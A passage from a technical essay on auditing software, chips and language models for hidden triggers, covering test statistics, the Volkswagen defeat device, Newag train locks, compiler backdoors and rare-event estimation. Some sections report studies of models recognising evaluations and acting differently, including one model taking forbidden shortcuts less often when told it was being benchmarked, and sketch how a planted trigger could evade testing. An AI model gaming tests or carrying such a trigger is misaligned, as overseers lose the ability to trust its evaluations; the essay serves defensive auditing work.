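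A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be of any severity. In Littlewood's view, the cautious policy is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean running since the last change. For a language model, the equivalent would be to restart the count after every round of fine-tuning.

Extrapolating from the rate of bug discovery is even less useful against a backdoor. A falling rate is evidence about bugs that behave like those already found, and a planted rule need not behave like them. Testers at Davis Lu's company would have found ordinary bugs at the same rate with or without the lock-out code in the software.

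### When the trigger is known

Most of the million years is spent waiting for something rare to happen. If the auditor knows the trigger and can simulate it, there is no need to wait. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take, on average, to see a failure in systems that get inputs at different rates, if a tester could supply an input every tenth of a second:

| How often the system gets an input in use | Expected test time |
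|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Every row of the table has the same requirement, at most a 10^-9 chance of failure in ten hours. A system that gets one input a month will probably get none in that time, so it can fail on about seven inputs in a hundred million and still comply. A tester who sends ten inputs a second can expect to see such a failure within 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that the table underestimates testing time, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking the output takes time too. They were interested in flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second and there is little prospect of testing enough. But an emergency shutdown or a missile's response to a launch signal belongs near the bottom of the table,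 with the systems that rarely get an input.

The same reasoning applies to the question of whether a Russian missile reverts to its wartime target. The chance that an accident both happens and sends the missile to that target is

$$
P(\text{accidental launch}) \times P(\text{reversion} \mid \text{accidental launch})
$$

Testing could safely measure the second factor but not the first. Engineers could send a detached guidance computer one false launch signal a minute and have 300 results in five hours. If the computer never reverted and the false signal resembled a real accident, the chance of reversion would be below 1%. If reversion is a fixed rule in the program, a single trial might reveal it.

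Operators of standby equipment have relied on this for a long time. A backup generator sits idle until the mains supply fails, and it can break down in the meantime without anyone noticing. Suppose that it breaks down at a constant rate λ, that nothing reveals the breakdown except a test, and that every test returns it to working order. At a time t after the last test, the chance that the generator is dead is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt while that number is small. If the power cut is equally likely to come at any moment between tests, which are T hours apart, the average chance is

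$$
\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}
$$

With λ = 10^-5 per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), this gives 0.0438, or about a 4.4% chance that the generator fails when the hospital needs it. Monthly tests would reduce that to less than 0.4%.

The formula's accuracy depends on what the test can detect. Suppose that the yearly test detects nine-tenths of possible breakdowns, and that the rest occur in a part that matters only under full load, which the test never applies. Those breakdowns accumulate for the whole life of the generator. Over 20 years they contribute an average of 8.8% to the risk, more than two-thirds of the total, compared with 3.9% from the breakdowns that the test detects.

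Software does not wear out, so a yearly test of an unchanged program would add little. Updates can change how it behaves, however, so an auditor who has staged a disabled account or a simulated launch should do so again whenever someone changes the code, the model or its surroundings.

### When tests differ from use

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how often the payload appears in tests. To extend this limit to real use, the auditor needs tests that follow the operational profile, which describes the inputs a system receives in real use and how often it receives each one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test distribution must be identical to the operational profile, not just similar.

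Their example is a dormant conditional behaviour. A particular combination of inputs switches a piece of critical software into maintenance mode, in which it gives an engineer useful information and stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records of past operation leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant. A customer then installs the software where that combination occasionally occurs. The new inputs otherwise match the old ones, but the software fails repeatedly despite its excellent record.

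A condition can also be missing from the records because nobody knows it exists. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Tests with a normal GPS signal would have missed this dependence, however many were run.

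In both examples, the gap between tests and use was an oversight. A condition can also be absent because a test is taking place, as with the diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test. A language model could do something similar if it can tell a test from real use, and there is now good evidence that many can.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the answers with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning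 to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise evaluations to near the level of American models within months.

Checking a model's answers for remarks about being tested is unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was being tested, and the signal in the activations hardly predicted which answers did.

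A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily behave differently in them, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they appeared to be under observation. Newer models may be more sensitive. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test environment, but in only 7% after the tester added a line calling the environment a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment, but the change is large.

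Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved the results considerably if the description was correct and worsened them considerably if it was wrong. Because the error can go in either direction, an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

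These studies show that a model has much of what a planted rule would need to wait for the end of testing, though none of them found such a rule. The rule would not have to distinguish tests from real use very accurately, because it could fire only on the inputs that look most clearly genuine. If it misread 10% of tests as real use and fired on all of those, it would go off about 30 times in 300 tests and the auditor would notice. But if it fired on only 5% of real uses and one test in 10,000, 300 tests would have just a 3% chance of catching it. In a service with a billion uses a day, it would still deliver its payload 50 million times daily.

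Replaying logged conversations from real users would make the tests harder to recognise. It would still leave out anything that users have not yet typed, including a trigger that someone is saving for later.

### When somebody chooses the trigger

Random testing also depends on the trigger having a reasonable chance of turning up. In the dishonest cash machine, where 9999 works for every card, a tester would need to try about 30,000 random PINs for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Trying every PIN in order would be certain to find it within 10,000 attempts, so there is no reason to test at random when the list of possible triggers is short.

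For a language model, the list is far too long. Suppose that the trigger is one exact string of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible strings is

$$
32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}
$$

A random string of five tokens therefore has about a 1 in 3 × 10^22 chance of being the trigger. At a billion strings a second, a tester would need just over a million years on average to find it. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 996 overlapping strings of five, so testing a billion of these prompts a second would cut the average to about a thousand years. The search can be shorter still if strings close to the trigger also activate the behaviour, but how much shorter depends on the model.

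A test record that puts p below one in a million describes a random ordinary user. An attacker who knows the string can send it, and the trigger is then certain to be present. Adversaries can change a program's environment at will, and Littlewood argues, about ordinary faults, that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

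Many clean tests can still be useful when there may be a backdoor. If the tests represent ordinary use, they show that ordinary users will seldom set it off by accident, which matters when the payload is dangerous. An auditor who reports a limit of 3/n should state whose use the tests represent and that the limit doesn't apply to anyone who already knows the trigger.

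## Reading the conditions in software and circuits

An auditor who can read a program can look for its trigger without waiting for it to turn up in testing. The auditor can list the program's branches, find the ones that tests never run, work out what input would run them, and decide whether each branch has a good reason to exist.

### Listing branches and measuring coverage

A branch is a point where a program can go more than one way, such as an "if" statement. Tools can list the branches from the source code or, less neatly, from the compiled program. A coverage tool then attaches a counter to each branch, runs the tests and reports which counters are still at zero. A counter can stay at zero even after three million clean tests, and the auditor can then examine that specific branch.

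Whether coverage testing exposes a hidden condition depends on how coverage is defined. The dishonest cash machine permits a transaction if the PIN matches the card or is 9999. Statement coverage requires tests to run every line at least once, and a single correct PIN runs the line containing this condition. Branch coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, which tests can achieve with one correct PIN and one wrong one, without ever entering 9999.

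DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators use for airborne software, sets a stricter rule for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Under this rule, modified condition/decision coverage, testers must show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. For the cash machine they need three tests:

| PIN matches card | PIN is 9999 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refuse |
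| Yes | No | Permit |
| No | Yes | Permit |

Testers can fill the last row only by typing 9999 with a card that has a different PIN. Under DO-178C, they must also derive their tests from the written requirements. No legitimate requirement mentions 9999, so the row would stay empty and the engineers would have to explain why. They might find a missing test or a missing requirement. If the code serves no requirement, it should be removed. If designers left it in for another configuration of the aircraft, the engineers must show that it cannot run by accident.

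A condition with n parts needs at least n + 1 tests under this rule, while testing every combination takes 2^n. Four tests would be enough for the three-part trigger that Blair described in Perimeter: one with all three parts true, and three with a different part false each time.

A programmer can still hide a condition from a branch counter by writing it as arithmetic:

`fee = fee * (date < 20271101)`

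Many programming languages treat "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so this line leaves the fee unchanged until 1 November 2027 and then makes it zero. The line has no branch, so a single test in 2026 gives it full coverage.

### Finding an input that reaches the branch

Suppose that coverage shows line 4 of this program has never run:

```
1  fee = amount * 2
2  if date >= 20271101:
3      if fee == 1994:
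4          delete_accounts()
5  return fee
```

No test in 2026 will reach line 4 unless the tester changes the clock. Even then, a tester who picks whole amounts between 1 and 10,000 at random has a one in ten thousand chance of reaching it on each attempt.

Symbolic execution, which James King described in 1976, gets there directly. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the inputs, say a for the amount and d for the date. After line 1, the fee is 2a. At line 2 the tool follows both possibilities and notes what each one assumes about d. It splits again at line 3. The path to line 4 has collected these assumptions:

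$$
d \ge 20271101 \quad \text{and} \quad 2a = 1994
$$

The tool passes the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy them. The solver returns a = 997 and d = 20271101, and the auditor can run that input on a copy of the system to see what happens.

The program has only two other paths, one for earlier dates and one for later dates with any other amount. The three paths cover every possible input, which no number of ordinary tests could do. If line 3 compared the fee with 1995 instead, the solver would report that no whole number satisfies the conditions, and the auditor would know that line 4 can never run.

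Real programs have far too many paths for a tool to check them all. Every independent "if" doubles the number, so 60 of them give about 10^18 paths, and a tool that checked a million a second would need more than 36,000 years. Loops add a path for each possible number of repetitions. Auditors therefore usually aim the tool at one suspicious branch and leave out whatever seems irrelevant to it, at the risk of missing something that matters.

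The auditor also has to specify which inputs to the program can vary. In Davis Lu's sabotage, the condition depended on the reply from the company's user register. A tool set to treat the reply "account enabled" as fixed would have reported the lock-out as impossible.

The solver fails on some conditions. For example, a program can run the user's text through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and compare the result with a stored number. The auditor can see that the program checks for a secret phrase but cannot work out the phrase. The auditor can still read the payload, unless the attacker has also encrypted it with a key that only the trigger supplies.

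### Deciding whether a branch belongs

Most of the branches that tests miss are legitimate, handling full disks, leap years, broken sensors and customers in countries where the product is not yet on sale. If a program has 2,000 of them and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes about eight working weeks, so it makes sense to start with the oddest. Conditions that depend on a date, a place or a particular person are worth checking early, especially if the branch stops something from working, as is anything the documentation leaves out.

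Documentation does not prove that a rule is legitimate, since the best-known cheating rule in the car industry had a name, a diagram and an entry in the manual.

### The Volkswagen diesel cars

Regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed, public schedule of speeds so that any laboratory can repeat the test. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

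The road measurements could not show why emissions were higher on the road than in tests, because hills, cold air or a faulty part can all raise them. But the gap was large enough for California's regulator to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software behaved differently during tests.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), reconstructed the rule from the software of the engine's control computer and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. When the engine starts, the software checks that temperatures and air pressure are within limits so wide that almost any drive satisfies them (the coolant may be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C). It then assumes that a test may be under way and looks for evidence against it. The main evidence is the distance driven, d, which the software compares with several pairs of curves. Each pair gives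 a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the distance at each moment of one kind of test. Leaving aside a few simpler checks, the car stays in test mode at time t only if

$$
\text{for some profile } i: \quad L_i(s) \le d(s) \le U_i(s) \quad \text{for every } s \le t
$$

A car being tested on rollers stays between the curves for that test, but in traffic it soon strays outside the curves for every test. The software then switches to its road settings, under which the engine can inject fuel differently and recirculate less exhaust gas.

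Assuming a test by default protected Volkswagen, because mistaking a road trip for a test did the company little harm, while the opposite mistake could have exposed the cheating. It also means that the dirty behaviour was rare only for regulators, since owners triggered it on most drives.

Software for some Passats, apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating, added a steering wheel check to three of the ten profiles. A car on rollers does not need to be steered, so these profiles were ruled out if the wheel turned more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for more than about a second.

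The documents call this rule the "customer-specific acoustic condition". They carry the copyright of Bosch, which made the control computers, and Contag and colleagues conclude that Bosch wrote the code while Volkswagen supplied the numbers. An auditor who only checked that the branch had a documented purpose would have passed it. But that purpose does not fit the condition, because engine noise has nothing to do with whether a car has covered the distance a government schedule prescribes. In 2005 the signal affected fuel injection and, in some versions, fuel pressure, but a document from January 2009 lists nine subsystems that use it.

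Measuring code coverage during an official test might have helped here, because it would have shown that the road settings went largely unused. A regulator with access to the code could then have asked what they were for.

To find out how widespread the rule was, the researchers wrote a tool called CurveDiff. It examines the code without running it, since running it outside a car would have been hard. The tool looks for places where the code reads two different curves at the same elapsed time and tests whether a third number lies between the results. It then extracts the curves, converts the speeds in the official test schedules into distances, and compares the two. Analysing a file took less than two minutes on average.

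| Stage of the search | Firmware images |
|---|---|
| Tried | 963 |
| Analysed successfully | 924 |
| Flagged as containing a potential defeat device | 406 |
| Flagged, with at least one active profile | 333 |
| Flagged, with a confirmed effect on exhaust recirculation settings | 247 |

The 406 flagged images are 44% of those analysed, but they don't show what share of Volkswagens cheated, because the files came from a repair portal and enthusiasts rather than a random sample of cars. In 73 of the flagged images, the code for the check was present but disabled, because its only profiles contained values that no drive could match. An auditor therefore has to read both the code and its settings. The researchers checked some of the results by hand but gave no count of false alarms. A false match seems unlikely where the curves follow an official schedule closely, but more likely where they are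 loose, as with one profile in the Passat software that fitted ten different tests.

CurveDiff also finds only rules built like Volkswagen's. The same researchers had to find a different kind in the Fiat 500X by reading. That car cleans out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine has run for 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes), and the standard European test of the time lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels had any mechanism to detect a laboratory test. This might be literally true, since a timer doesn't detect anything. But the documents label one set of logic "real driving" and the other "homologation cycle" (the official approval test), and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for needing both.

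### The Newag trains

In the Volkswagen case the company confessed before outsiders published the details. The Polish train manufacturer Newag denies everything.

In 2022 a regional operator, Lower Silesian Railways, sent some of its Newag Impuls trains to an independent workshop, SPS, for overhaul. Afterwards the trains would not start. RailTarget reports that when SPS used a working Impuls to tow one of them, the working train stopped too. More than half of the operator's Impuls trains were soon out of service. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", which nobody could find in 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS, which was paying penalties for each day of delay, hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

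The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it, which means translating machine code back into something that people can read, according to Woźniak, in *Newag admits*. They reported several conditions under which a train would refuse to move or would display a false fault:

- The train had spent a certain number of days at a location that matched an independent workshop, according to its GPS receiver.
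- It had stood idle for too long, in some versions wherever it was.
- Somebody had replaced a component with one whose serial number the software did not recognise.
- A certain date had passed.
- The train had covered a million kilometres, a condition that Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, mention.

Reading the code can reveal details of the date condition that testing would probably miss. According to the researchers, one train reported a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer presumably meant "on or after 21 November 2021", but the code compares the three numbers separately, so the condition holds on only 21 days a year, from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December. A tester who set the clock to a random later date would have about a 6% chance of seeing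 the fault.

The researchers also found that a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the locks, until a later software update removed this function. They examined 29 trains from several operators and found locks in 24. Woźniak reports that Poland's national computer emergency team considered their conclusions trustworthy.

In its own chronology (2025), Newag says that its software "is and always has been" free of anything designed to age the product. It blames poor work by SPS. Radio Kraków reported the company as also saying that it had been alerting the authorities to unauthorised tampering with train software since 2022, and that nobody had produced evidence that it deliberately installed faulty software.

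The claim that SPS damaged the trains is weak, because trains that had not yet gone for repair also failed, as Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* notes, and because other operators' trains had the locks too. Tampering by somebody else is harder to rule out. Decompiled software can show what a rule does but usually not who wrote it. The reported locations suggest a motive, since locking trains at independent workshops would send repair work back to the manufacturer, but a motive doesn't prove authorship. Newag's dated source code and its records of each update would be much better evidence. An auditor without them should record the locks as well supported and their origin as disputed.

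Newag demanded that operators withdraw the unlocked trains from service, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. It also sued SPS and the researchers in a Warsaw court for copyright infringement, seeking almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). The trial opened on 28 August 2024. By then, according to the title of Woźniak's article, Newag had admitted that the researchers "did not modify software" in the trains. This admission weakens the argument that the unlocked trains were unsafe. Woźniak also cites a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors in it. It is up to the Polish court to decide how far that ruling protects a workshop and the experts it hires.

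Separately, prosecutors in Kraków took over a criminal investigation after the researchers went public in December 2023. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announces an audit, begun in March 2024, of a regional government's purchase of 17 Newag trains. The copyright suit was still running in July 2025, and none of these proceedings had by then produced a public finding about who installed the locks. An auditor in 2026 should therefore still record the matter as "alleged and denied".

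### Circuits that tests never exercise

A chip design also starts as text, which engineers write in a hardware description language. Software turns this text into millions of logic gates, each of which combines a few signals that are either 0 or 1. Companies buy parts of the design from outside suppliers, and any supplier could add a circuit that activates only when a rare combination of signals occurs.

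Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, proposed unused circuit identification, a method related to code coverage. A planted circuit may pass a signal through unchanged until its trigger appears. If the designers' tests never include the trigger, the signal leaving the circuit equals the signal entering it throughout every test, as if a plain wire connected them. The method lists all pairs of signals in which one feeds into the other, simulates the tests, and removes each pair whose values ever differ. It then flags the circuits between the remaining pairs as suspicious.

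The method caught all the attacks that the researchers had built into an open-source processor, but it also flagged harmless circuits that the tests had not exercised. The rate of false alarms depends on the tests. Adding a test can only shorten the list of flagged circuits, so a thorough test suite leaves fewer harmless ones on it. Hicks and colleagues designed their system, BlueChip, to tolerate these errors. It removes every flagged circuit and has software do the circuit's job if a program needs it. Removing a harmless circuit therefore slows the processor somewhat, and nobody has to decide whether the circuit was malicious. Researchers later tried something similar on neural networks by pruning neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs.

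An attacker who knows how unused circuit identification (UCI) works can evade it. In *Defeating UCI* (2011), Sturton, Hicks and colleagues built malicious circuits that mix trigger logic with working logic, so that no pair of signals stays equal throughout the tests. UCI therefore does not flag these circuits, even though the tests do not reveal their payload.

Unused circuit identification needs the chip's design, but a factory could also alter a chip during manufacture, and the buyer of the finished chip can only apply inputs and watch outputs. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) designed *MERO* for this case. It assumes that the buyer has a trustworthy copy of the original design and that an attacker will build a trigger from rare signal values. The method simulates the design with random inputs and records which values internal signals take less than, say, 20% of the time. It then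 changes the test inputs one bit at a time, keeping changes that produce more of these rare values, until each rare value has occurred at least N times.

Repetition matters because the attacker's trigger probably needs several rare values at once, and the tester doesn't know which. Suppose that it needs q of them, each with a probability of 0.2 and independent of the others. Among N tests in which one of them occurs, the expected number in which all the others occur too is

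$$
N \times 0.2^{\,q-1}
$$

With N = 1,000 and a trigger of four rare values, the expected number of tests that hit the trigger is eight. With eight rare values, it is 0.013, so the tests would probably miss the trigger. On a set of standard benchmark circuits, MERO detected at least as many planted trojans as random testing, with about 85% fewer tests. However, an attacker needs only a few more gates to add conditions to the trigger, and each added condition divides the expected number of hits by five.

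MERO checks whether a chip's output differs from that of the simulated design. It does not flag particular circuits, so it does not produce a list of harmless circuits flagged by mistake. However, an ordinary manufacturing defect can also cause a difference in output. If the trojan was in the design from the start, the simulation contains it too and the outputs match.

### When the program that runs is not the one on the page

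All of this assumes the auditor is reading what the machine will execute. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed what a dishonest compiler could do in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's compiler detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and adds a secret password that works for every account. The login program's source code stays clean, but the trick would be visible in the compiler's own source. The compiler therefore also detects when it is compiling itself and adds both tricks to the new copy, so Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source. Every compiler built with the compromised one is also compromised, even though no source code contains the rule. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny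 will protect you" if you have not written all the code yourself.

Attackers have since used a simpler version. In 2020 intruders at SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, installed a program on the machine that compiled the company's product. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that this program waited for the compiler to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then shipped the result to thousands of customers as a normal update. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation.

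David Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, tests for Thompson's trick by using an unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source. The result should behave like an untampered version of the suspect compiler, although its machine code will differ. The auditor then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler really came from that source, the second result should match its binary bit for bit, and any difference needs explaining. The comparison fails only if both compilers carry the same trick or if the build is not repeatable, which is one reason some projects require reproducible builds.

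The other remedy is to read the machine code, as the researchers did with both the cars and the trains. This is slower, and the original names and comments are usually gone. But any rule the machine follows has to be in the compiled file in some form, even if the source code omits it. The auditor should also check that this file matches the one on cars or trains in service, for example by copying the installed file from a few of them without warning.

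## Estimating the probability of a behaviour too rare to observe

A language model has no code branches to read, so an auditor has to estimate how often it misbehaves by sampling its answers. If the misbehaviour occurs once in ten million uses, 10,000 clean tests show only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are two standard statistical methods for estimating such small probabilities more efficiently. Both deliberately make the rare event more common in the sample, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

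### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that ordinary use produces the input x, and let 1_A(x) be 1 if x sets off the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of p(x) over all the inputs that set it off. Now choose another distribution, q, that produces those inputs more often, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

$$
P(A) = \sum_x p(x)\,1_A(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,1_A(x)
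$$

The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from q. The auditor can therefore draw n inputs from q, run the system on each, and calculate

$$
\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,1_A(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}
$$

If an input that triggers the behaviour is a thousand times more common under q than in ordinary use, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is right on average as long as every input that triggers the behaviour in ordinary use can also occur under q.

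For example, take a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 5 is 2.9 × 10^-7. If an auditor draws 10,000 such numbers, there is a 99.7% chance that none exceeds 5. Suppose that the auditor instead draws them from a bell curve of the same width centred on 5. About half now exceed 5, and each of those gets the weight

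$$
w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5x}
$$

A draw of exactly 5 counts as about 3.7 millionths of a hit, and a draw of 6 as 25 billionths. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the average squared weight, counting draws below 5 as zero. This average is e^25 × P(Z > 10), or about 5.5 × 10^-13, which is 6.7 times the square of the true answer. With 10,000 draws, the relative standard error is therefore √((6.7 − 1)/10,000), or about 2.4%. Plain sampling would need six billion draws to be as accurate.

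A poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong without any warning. If the auditor centres q on 10, nearly every draw exceeds 5, so the sampling appears to work. But over 90% of the original curve's probability above 5 lies between 5 and 5.5, and 10,000 draws from q have only about a 3% chance of including a number in that range. In more than four runs out of five, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true value.

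### Multilevel splitting

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which q to use but can measure how close each case comes to the event. Let s(x) be a score that reaches τ when the event happens, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ, with L₀ so low that every case exceeds it. A case that reaches the last level must have passed all the others, so

$$
P(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})
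$$

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample, even if the product is tiny.

For the normal example, the score is the number itself. The auditor draws 1,000 numbers, and the top tenth turn out to lie above roughly 1.28. The auditor keeps those 100 and makes 900 new ones by changing the survivors slightly, rejecting any change that falls below 1.28. A change to a more probable number always stands, while a change to a less probable one stands with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. This rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, keeps the numbers distributed as the bell curve is above 1.28. The top tenth of the new set lie above about 2.33, and the auditor repeats the process. After six such steps the level is about 4.75, and 28.7% of the numbers above it also exceed 5:

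$$
P(Z > 5) \approx 0.1^6 \times 0.287 = 2.87 \times 10^{-7}
$$

This takes 6,400 draws and gives a standard error of at least 24%. The real error is larger because the new numbers resemble the survivors they came from.

Splitting suits the AT&T switch fault, which occurred when two calls reached a recovering processor within a hundredth of a second of each other. The score could be the shortest gap between two calls, with levels at one second, a tenth of a second and so on. An engineer with a realistic traffic simulator could estimate how often the gap falls below a hundredth of a second without waiting for it to happen.

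### Small models and a flawed scoring rule

A language model's misbehaviour can be rare for two reasons. The prompt that causes it may be rare, or the model may respond badly to an ordinary prompt only occasionally, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Early work removed the second source of randomness by always choosing the top-ranked token.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple event, in which a random input makes the model choose one particular token next. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters and Spanish words. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

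Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that raised the model's score for the target token. Another recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With n inputs this gives n² combinations, so tens of thousands of runs yield billions of artificial cases. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Importance sampling performed best, followed by the activation method, and both beat plain sampling.

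That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty was

$$
\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1
$$

The penalty is zero for an exact estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Many of the methods returned zero for some tokens, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An auditor couldn't make this adjustment, because it requires the true probabilities that the auditor is trying to find.

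Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a replacement in July 2026 that scores the estimates as they are. Its penalty is

$$
\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt
$$

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's. Parulekar and Liu also weight the penalties so that an event's rarity has little effect on how much it counts.

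A new method applies multilevel splitting to activations and scores them by the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. At α = 1.5, it beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the older activation method beat it because that method tends to overestimate, which avoids the heavy penalty for underestimating. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The best method therefore depends on whether the auditor is more worried about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

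The new comparison still has weak points. At a probability of 10^-9, the "true" value comes from about four hits in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is about 48%. Splitting on activations can also reach combinations of activation values that no text would produce. Nobody has shown that the results from four-layer models hold for the much larger models that people use.

### Whole answers from commercial models

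Later research studied complete answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often models run on far too long or repeat themselves. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and answers, so it works on models whose weights are secret. It represents a prompt as 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, and each prompt is scored by the length of the answer it produces.

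With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers exceeded 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and in the fourth round about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target was 3.35 × 10^-4, after 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with as many prompts would produce about one such answer on average, too few for a reliable estimate.

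Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling for four combinations of model and behaviour, and the averages of five runs agreed. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Their prompts are strings of loosely related tokens that few users would type, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them at first. Taking the tokens from a different model's vocabulary changed one estimate from 54.5% to 0.93%. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't measure how often users will see the behaviour.

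A program can also learn which inputs to favour. *Cross-entropy* methods do this by running a small batch, shifting q towards the inputs that failed, and repeating. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes this approach for benchmarks where models score almost perfectly. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand questions. The method works because the failures cluster in particular kinds of question.

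### Rare answers to a single prompt

Even with the prompt fixed, a few tries can miss a rare behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-ranked token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

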